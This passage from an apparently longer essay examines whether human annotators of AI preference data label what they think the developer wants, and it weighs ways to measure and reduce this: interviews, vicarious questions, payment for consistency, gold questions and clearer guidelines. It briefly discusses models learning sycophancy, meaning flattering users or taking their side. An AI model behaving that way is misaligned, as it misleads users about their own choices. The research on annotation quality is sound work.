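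They then asked whether inconsistent annotators affect the overall verdict. For each annotator, they measured how much ratings varied among prompts on the same theme, such as self-harm, and divided this by how much they varied among randomly chosen prompts. They treated a high ratio as a sign of inconsistency. The more consistent half of annotators rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average, so the inconsistent ratings weren't just noise around the same average.

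According to the paper's main text, filtering out the inconsistent annotators flips the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts, but the appendix gives smaller numbers. In a simulation, Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and took the majority view on whether it scored above 50. Drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 of 150 prompts (11%), and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11 (7%). Together they make 28 prompts, or just under 19%, which may be where the larger figure comes from. But only the 17 prompts show the effect of removing the inconsistent annotators. Similarly, the 13 points are the gap between the two halves, so removing one half would move the overall average by only about half as much.

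The ratio may also be misleading for careful annotators. Li and colleagues deliberately included prompts at many levels of harm, so two prompts on the same theme could differ widely. An annotator who rated a worried question about self-harm differently from a request for methods would vary more within the theme than one who marked everything on the subject as dangerous. By this measure, the less discriminating annotator could look more consistent.

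None of this is direct evidence of requester-pleasing. People can also answer inconsistently because they have no opinion, are sensitive to wording, misread the question or change mood. Ghafouri and colleagues also consider inattention, but report that the inconsistencies persist among people who passed attention checks. Participants in PluriHarms were told to use their own values, so they had less reason than most annotators to look for someone else's.

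Requester-pleasing can also be perfectly consistent. An annotator who has decided that the developer likes warnings can reward them every time, whatever the wording, and pass every test of stability. Ghafouri and colleagues recognise a similar limit in their checks, which can't detect someone who consistently uses a different meaning of "helpful" from the one the developer intended.

Filtering for consistency could therefore make requester-pleasing worse. Suppose 30 of 100 annotators always answer for the developer and the other 70 answer honestly, but 35 of the honest ones are erratic. If a filter removes only those 35, the share who answer for the developer rises from 30% to 46%. In the example with the warnings, support for A would rise from 51% to 58%, assuming the erratic annotators had the same average preferences as the other honest ones.

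People may also change their answers because they want to shape the AI themselves. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) tested this in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. They told some participants that their decisions would train AI. *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, WashU's account of the research, describes five experiments with roughly 200 to 300 people each. Those who thought they were training an AI were more likely to refuse unfair splits, even when it cost them money, and kept doing so after hearing that the training had stopped.

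These participants departed from their ordinary behavior, apparently to teach the AI their own idea of fairness. Some may have guessed that the researchers hoped to see fairness, which would be a demand effect. P-8 similarly hoped to make moderation systems more lenient. Such annotators act as if they had the authority that Coyne describes, whether or not the developer meant to give it to them.

### Who likes the flattery?

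A reward model that favours flattering responses might have learned this from annotators who like flattery, or from annotators who find it tiresome but think the developer wants a friendly product. Only the second group is trying to please the requester, but both groups produce the same labels.

The evidence for the first kind is better. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk summarise research by Sharma and colleagues, who analysed existing preference data and found that people were more likely to prefer responses that matched a user's views. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) describes a study by Cheng and colleagues in which people trusted and preferred an AI that took their side, even though its advice made them less inclined to act constructively. People who like being agreed with can choose the agreeable response without guessing what the developer wants.

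This motive should be strongest when the annotator is also the user. In Anthropic's 2022 project, annotators held the conversations themselves, so any flattery was directed at the person about to judge the response. The OpenAI contractors in Cox's investigation rate responses to other people's prompts, so they might still like a warm tone, but the compliments are meant for someone else.

Requester-pleasing can also work against flattery. In leaked guidelines, OpenAI told contractors to make ChatGPT less sycophantic. Suppose A is now a plain answer and B a flattering one, with the same numbers as before. Contractors mildly prefer the flattery, so when they answer for themselves they choose the plain answer 38% of the time. If they answer for OpenAI in 30% of cases, the plain answer narrowly wins. OpenAI would presumably welcome that result, and under extension it would be right to. But the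 same labels would mislead a researcher who wanted to know how much people enjoy flattery.

Annotators may choose flattering responses because they think the developer wants them or because they enjoy flattery themselves. If they are wrong about what the developer wants, the developer can correct them, and those who were only trying to please it should stop choosing flattering responses. Those who enjoy flattery will continue to prefer it. The developer can tell them to set that preference aside, but their ratings will then reflect the developer's standard rather than their own taste. Coyne raises the possibility that sycophancy comes partly from developers having the wrong idea of what annotators are for, but leaves the question open.

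### The missing link to a trained model

No known study traces requester-pleasing from annotators' beliefs about a developer, through their labels, to the behavior of a trained language model. Evidence supports the separate steps, but the size of the combined effect is unknown.

The most nearly complete evidence comes from a study using a simple computer game. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) taught people how a vehicle on a grid earns and loses points, then asked them to compare pairs of short routes. One group saw how many points each route had earned. Another saw how far each route fell short of the best possible play, called regret. A control group saw neither. Each group had about 40 people.

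Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues didn't tell anyone to use the numbers, but people who saw them made choices that fitted the displayed quantity better than the control group's choices did. The researchers then trained reward functions on the choices, each time assuming the rule that the display had encouraged. The resulting reward functions generally led the vehicle to near-perfect play more often than those trained on the control group's choices.

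In a second experiment, researchers openly taught people to judge routes by points or by regret, and people again followed the rule they had learned. Teaching regret improved the learned reward functions, but teaching points led to comparatively poor ones, so labels that fitted the intended rule more closely didn't always produce a better system. When the researchers taught the rules in one game and collected choices in another, only the points rule carried over, perhaps because regret is harder to work out and people were tired.

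The participants were probably not trying to please the requester. They already knew how the vehicle scored, so a number on the screen may only have saved them some arithmetic. Those who learned a rule were following an instruction. The experiments also used routes on a grid, where the researchers knew the true value of everything, but there is no known true value for the quality of a poem.

Outsiders can't easily look for the effect in real language models. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model had been released with all of its human preference data and an account of how the developer collected it. D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) examined OpenAI's public technical reports and product documents from 2017 onwards in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*. They point out that raters are told in advance what counts as good behavior, and that developers filter out or merge disagreements afterwards.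 They conclude that companies disclose too little about this for anyone to judge properly whose values the models reflect.

Publishing the labels alone wouldn't settle the matter, because a researcher would also need to know what the annotators thought the developer wanted.

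## How to measure and reduce requester-pleasing

The obvious way to find out what annotators thought the developer wanted is to ask them afterwards. Orne (1969), in *Demand characteristics and the concept of quasi-controls*, recommended this but warned of a "pact of ignorance", in which neither participant nor experimenter wants to probe very deeply. A participant who admits that she worked out the experiment's purpose may have her session excluded, and the experimenter then has to recruit someone else.

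Annotators and requesters have even more to lose if an annotator says she guessed what the requester wanted. She would be admitting that she withheld her own judgment, and the requester would have to doubt labels that have already cost money. Orne suggested having a different investigator ask the questions. For annotation, an outsider could interview annotators after the requester has paid them.

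Orne also worried that people might work out a study's purpose only during the interview. He suggested stopping separate groups at different points in a long experiment and questioning each group once. A developer could question some annotators after training and others after a month of work, to learn when annotators form an idea of what the developer wants.

### Guesses from people who never label

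In what Orne called the non-experiment, the researcher shows the room, the equipment and the instructions to people who never take part in the study, then asks them to answer as if they had gone through the procedure. Orne classed this method and the interviews as "quasi-controls" because they reveal what participants could have inferred but, unlike a true control group, can't measure the effect of a treatment.

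To adapt the non-experiment to annotation, a researcher would recruit people from the annotators' pool and show them the instructions, worked examples and any feedback on practice items. The recruits would guess what kind of response the requester wants, and the researcher would compare their guesses with the real labels.

The method is most useful when the guesses disagree. If 52 out of 100 people think the requester favours responses with warnings and 48 think the opposite, the instructions probably don't push the labels in one direction. If 90 think the requester favours warnings, most annotators could probably pick up the same cue, and the requester can rewrite the instructions before buying labels.

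A match between the guesses and the real labels is harder to interpret. Orne stressed that it shows only that participants could have guessed what the experimenter expected, not that they acted on the guess. Annotators and outsiders may both favour an accurate response simply because it is better. Busy annotators may also never wonder what the requester wants until asked.

In his hypnosis research, Orne had some people pretend to be hypnotised in front of an experimenter who didn't know who was pretending. A developer could similarly hire a few people to choose whatever they think the developer would like, and mix them in with the ordinary annotators. If reviewers and quality checks can't pick them out, those checks don't protect the data from requester-pleasing. The test wouldn't show how many ordinary annotators were doing the same thing, though.

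### Asking for two answers

Researchers can also ask annotators which response they prefer and which they expect the requester to choose. Studies of disagreement already use a similar method, vicarious annotation. *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers* (2023) introduced a version for offensive speech, and in *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective* (2024), Pandita, Weerasooriya and colleagues asked raters how they thought other people would label each item.

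With three randomly chosen groups, the answers give an estimate of s, the share of labels in which annotators answer for the developer. One group labels as usual, and a share P of its labels favour response A. Another group reports its own preferences to an outsider, and a share O favour A. The last group predicts the requester's choice, and a share E name A. If ordinary labels are a mixture of the other two kinds of answer, then

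s = (P − O) / (E − O)

In the earlier example about warnings, A won 38% of honest comparisons, 82% of those in which annotators answered for the developer, and 51% overall. The formula gives 13/44, or about 30%, as the share of comparisons answered for the developer, which matches the share used in the example.

The estimate is accurate only if the "own preference" answers are. If some people still try to please when they talk to the outsider, and O comes out at 44% instead of 38%, the estimate of s falls to 18%. When E and O are close, the formula divides by a small number and the result is mostly noise.

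People may also struggle to keep the two questions apart. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) asked annotators how offensive a post seemed "to you" and how offensive it could seem "to anyone". The answers correlated at 0.857 overall and 0.696 for vulgar posts, and the researchers averaged them into a single score. Perhaps annotators assumed that others felt as they did, or hardly noticed the difference in wording. Asking one person both questions could also make the answers differ more, because she may infer that the researcher expects a difference. Putting each question to a separate group avoids this.

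### Opposite cues, and how many annotators they need

The bounding method, which de Quidt and colleagues recommend when doubts remain despite good design, would also work on labels. One group of annotators reads that the requester expects cautious responses to do better, and another reads that the requester expects direct responses to do better. Both groups compare the same pairs and are told to give their own preference. Without that instruction, a conscientious annotator might treat the stated expectation as a rule, and the test would measure rule-following instead of requester-pleasing.

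Orne made a similar point about experiments, where people tend to do as they are told. In a lie-detector study, he and Gustafson gave students background information instead of telling them how to behave. Some students read that only psychopaths and habitual liars could fool the machine, so they presumably hoped it would catch them. Others read that intelligent, mature people could fool it. The experimenters then told each student, at random, that the machine had or hadn't caught them. Whether students wanted to be caught or to fool the machine, those who hadn't got the result they wanted showed stronger skin responses in the next trial when they heard their secret number. Plausible background information can therefore be a powerful cue.

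The size of a labelling test depends on the shift the researcher wants to detect. Suppose the cautious response wins 50% of comparisons in one group and 55% in the other. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference d at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = 2 × 7.85 × 0.25 / d²

independent judgments. The 7.85 is roughly (1.96 + 0.84)². A significant result requires a difference of 1.96 standard errors, and the extra 0.84 gives an 80% chance of reaching it. The 0.25 is the variance of a choice between two equally popular options. With d = 0.05, n is 1,570.

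Judgments from the same annotator aren't independent, because someone who prefers the more cautious response in one pair will tend to prefer it in the next. If each annotator makes m judgments, and any two judgments by the same annotator have a correlation of ρ, the researcher has to multiply n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 20 judgments each and a correlation of 0.05, the multiplier is 1.95, so each group needs about 3,060 judgments from 153 annotators.

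| Shift to detect | Judgments per annotator | Correlation | Judgments per group | Annotators per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 55% | 20 | 0.05 | 3,060 | 153 |
| 50% to 55% | 100 | 0.05 | 9,340 | 93 |
| 50% to 55% | 20 | 0.20 | 7,540 | 377 |
| 50% to 52% | 20 | 0.05 | 19,130 | 957 |

Extra labels from the same people add little information. If the correlation between one annotator's labels is 0.05, they never provide more information than 20 independent judgments, however many she produces. A pilot study should check this assumed correlation, because at 0.20 the test would need to be more than twice as large.

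The first design in the table is affordable. Its two groups make 6,120 judgments. At five minutes per judgment and Prolific's minimum of $8 an hour, the annotators' pay comes to about $4,100, less than 1% of the $500,000 labelling contract that Lambert describes as fairly small. The test could also detect a plausible effect, since in the earlier online experiments, merely announcing a hypothesis had an average effect equivalent to a shift from 50% to about 56%.

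A small gap between the groups could still be misleading, because one sentence may not outweigh what annotators have learned from months of feedback. The test is therefore more reliable with new annotators than experienced ones. Even with new annotators, a test of this size would miss a real five-point shift one time in five.

A large gap doesn't have to come from requester-pleasing either. In *Incentives to Counter Bias in Human Computation*, Faltings, Pu and colleagues (2014) had people on Mechanical Turk count the cameras, phones and similar devices in a photograph of a crowd, which contained 34. When the instructions mentioned that earlier images had contained 60 on average, the error in the average answer rose from about 1 to 5.6. The answers moved towards 60 but didn't bunch there, though they might have if people had simply been giving the number the requester seemed to expect. Faltings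 and colleagues attribute the shift to anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to move towards a number they have just seen.

### Paying for consistency instead of agreement

Annotators would have less reason to guess the requester's opinion if their pay didn't depend on matching it. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways to monitor people who label preferences. A company can have an expert label some of the same pairs and count how often the annotator agrees. It can also show the annotator some pairs twice and count how often she repeats her choice.

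Expert checks work badly on matters of taste. Suppose 70% of annotators and 70% of experts prefer A. A careful annotator then agrees with an expert 58% of the time, while one who flips a coin for a fifth of her labels agrees 56.4% of the time. The difference is much clearer when annotators see the same pair twice. If careful annotators repeat their choice 99% of the time, the coin-flipper repeats hers only 89% of the time.

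Liu and colleagues calculated how many expert checks a company would need on four real preference datasets. On three of them, where most comparisons were close, reducing the error rate to a reasonable level took 100 to 500 checks per annotator, even under very favourable assumptions. They point out that a company with enough experts for that could have them do the labelling instead.

They also compare paying a bonus to annotators who pass a cutoff with raising pay in proportion to the score. With a cutoff, annotators can reduce their effort until they are only just likely to pass. In the model, the company's loss from being unable to observe effort directly shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) under the bonus and 1/n under proportional pay, where n is the number of checked labels. If these rates held exactly, going from 100 checks to 400 would cut the loss to 44% of its former size under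 the bonus and to 25% under proportional pay.

Paying annotators for consistency would remove the incentive described in the model of one label. An annotator would lose money only for contradicting herself, so her guess about the requester's key would no longer affect her pay, and even a slight preference for honesty would be enough to make her give her own answer. This works only if the requester also stops using agreement with the key to decide whom to rehire.

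Like filtering for consistency, this payment rule wouldn't catch annotators who consistently pleased the requester. Liu and colleagues' model doesn't include such people, since its annotators either judge carefully or choose at random. Someone who always picked the longer response would also look careful.

Faltings and colleagues still paid annotators for agreement but paid less for common answers. Under their rule, an annotator who matches another, randomly chosen annotator earns a bonus divided by the share of earlier answers that gave the same label. If 80% of earlier answers favoured A and the rest favoured B, a match on B pays four times as much as a match on A. An annotator who prefers B then earns more on average by answering B if she thinks the other annotator has more than a 20% chance of choosing it. Under ordinary agreement pay, that chance would have to be more than 50%.

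In the counting task, the rule corrected the bias from the misleading average and improved accuracy by up to 80%. It is simpler for annotators than Bayesian truth serum because they don't have to predict everyone's answers. But the photograph had a correct count, and like Bayesian truth serum, the rule gives an annotator little reason to be honest if she thinks her colleagues are answering to please the requester.

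The way a requester turns scores into money also affects whether annotators have reason to answer honestly. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025) point out in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* that such schemes usually make honesty the best way to get a high average score, but not always the best way to win a bonus. Suppose honest answers reliably score 5, while a gamble on the popular answer scores 8 half the time and 0 otherwise. The gamble averages only 4, but if the bonus starts at 6, only the gamble can win it. They found that no existing scheme naturally avoids this problem without strong assumptions.

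### Gold questions that have answers

A requester can limit gold questions to items on which an honest, attentive person could hardly disagree. For *D3CODE* (2024), an international dataset on offensive language, researchers included five undeniably inoffensive messages among each person's 40 items. Someone with unusual views about insults could easily pass these checks. The researchers removed anyone who failed even one, which left 4,309 participants.

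*Ruddit* (2021), a dataset of Reddit comments, encouraged annotators to follow their instincts about which comments were more offensive. But the researchers labelled about 5% of the data themselves to use as gold questions. They barred anyone who matched fewer than 70% of those labels from further work and discarded everything that person had done. This risked excluding people for having different instincts if some gold comparisons were close.

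Close comparisons are common in preference data, and they would make poor gold questions. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a large preference dataset built by people and AI models together, reports that even trained annotators kept finding pairs they couldn't confidently judge.

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) followed up the work on contracts with *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, which argues that gold questions should have near-certain answers and look like ordinary items. They chose the pairs that an existing reward model was most confident about. In an experiment with 90 people on Prolific, they compared these questions with instructions such as "Please select the first option". The realistic gold questions better distinguished people who labelled the other items accurately from those who didn't.

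A reward model's confidence reflects how people labelled earlier data. If earlier annotators all rewarded warnings because they thought a developer liked them, the model could be very confident that the response with more warnings is better. That pair might then become a gold question, and the next annotator would be penalised for disagreeing with the earlier annotators' guess about the developer. Liu and colleagues suggest that experts review the candidate gold questions. The experts would need to look for a reason one answer is correct, such as an arithmetic mistake in the other, and not just ask whether they agree.

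### Saying whose judgment counts

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, argue that requesters should decide whether they want annotators to express their own beliefs or apply one rule, and then say so. They randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20, and each group labelled the same 200 tweets.

| Question | Guidance | Average agreement | Agreement beyond chance (κ) |
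|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

In a study by Röttger and colleagues, detailed guidelines greatly increased agreement among annotators, but a short definition didn't. The group with the short definition disagreed about much the same tweets as the group that gave personal views. The researchers conclude that people with little guidance fall back on their own opinions. These results are modest evidence against widespread requester-pleasing on that task, because a shared guess about what the researchers wanted should have raised agreement. However, annotators who each guessed differently would have produced the same results.

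Asking for personal opinions is a mistake when the job is to apply a rule, since 20 annotators could apply 20 different rules. The requester should write better guidelines instead, especially if the rule is counterintuitive. *In Search of Ambiguity* (2021) points out that requesters usually judge annotators by what the instructions were meant to say, even when they were unclear, and proposes adding clarifying examples. Under Coyne's extension model, this help lets annotators work with less guesswork.

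Personal opinions are also expensive to collect, because a representative picture of people's views on one item takes dozens or even hundreds of annotators, according to Röttger and colleagues. They cite a study in which 641 people rated the toxicity of only 15 examples.

A requester who wants personal opinions can tell annotators which items have no correct answer. *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022), a guide to documenting datasets, includes a hypothetical project whose organisers tell annotators that they expect varied interpretations and want each person's best judgment. The organisers assume this will encourage people to draw on their own experience, but the example is invented and provides no evidence that it would.

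They also accept that some annotators will "simply give answers they think we want", and assume that these answers will be randomly distributed. That assumption is probably the weakest part of the plan, because annotators who have read the same instructions are likely to make similar guesses about what the requester wants.

Telling annotators which items have no correct answer makes gold questions easier to spot. Annotators would know that the requester can't mark their answers to the other items wrong, and some would rush through those. A requester could use repeated pairs to check these items for consistency and use gold questions for the factual ones. Annotators would then have a reason to take care with both kinds of item, without having to share the requester's taste.

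### Hiding the favourite and making room for disagreement

Drivers in Dell and colleagues' Bangalore experiment chose the worse video much more often when the interviewer said it was hers. A developer can remove this cue by not telling annotators which response came from its own model. It should also shuffle the order of the responses and remove any that name their maker. Experienced annotators may still recognise a model by its style, and if they know who the client is, they may guess which style it prefers.

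Hiding the client's name as well would give annotators fewer clues about what the requester wants, but some annotators surveyed by Huang and colleagues wanted to know which platform would use their labels. A requester could explain what users need from a response without revealing which model it hopes will win.

A "no preference" option would help people who would otherwise choose based on a faint cue. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) notes that preference datasets rarely offer one, because a tie seems to carry no useful information about the two responses. The option isn't a complete remedy, since most of the men in Bangalore picked one of two identical videos even though they could say the two looked the same.

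Annotators also need a way to object to an instruction or a gold answer. *CrowdWorkSheets* recommends choosing a platform that lets them send feedback, and Huang and colleagues advise requesters to give reasons when they reject work. Neither tested whether these practices reduce requester-pleasing. Objecting should also be quick, since even a little extra typing made Beck and colleagues' participants less willing to reject a suggestion.

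### What weaker checks let through

All these remedies give annotators more freedom to disagree, which careless annotators can exploit. Huang and colleagues discarded survey responses from people who had met the fairly loose entry requirement of a 97% approval rate and 100 completed tasks. They spotted spam most easily from the written answers, a clue that preference labels don't provide because they are just clicks.

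Annotators' use of AI makes the problem worse. Huang and colleagues cite a 2023 study estimating that 33% to 46% of annotators on a summarising task had used a language model. An annotator who pastes each pair of responses into a chatbot and submits its choices could pass factual gold questions and give fairly consistent answers on repeated pairs, so neither check would reliably reveal that the labels reflect the chatbot's output.

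Minimum task times don't solve this. In Huang and colleagues' survey, 41.5% of annotators said that when a task had a minimum time, they spent the extra time on other things, and 22.4% said a requester had unfairly rejected their work for being too fast.

Huang and colleagues suggest paid qualification tasks, which let a requester find careful people before the main job without rejecting much work later. These tasks should use questions with correct answers, so that they don't reward guessing the requester's taste. OpenAI's hiring test for InstructGPT may have rewarded such guessing.
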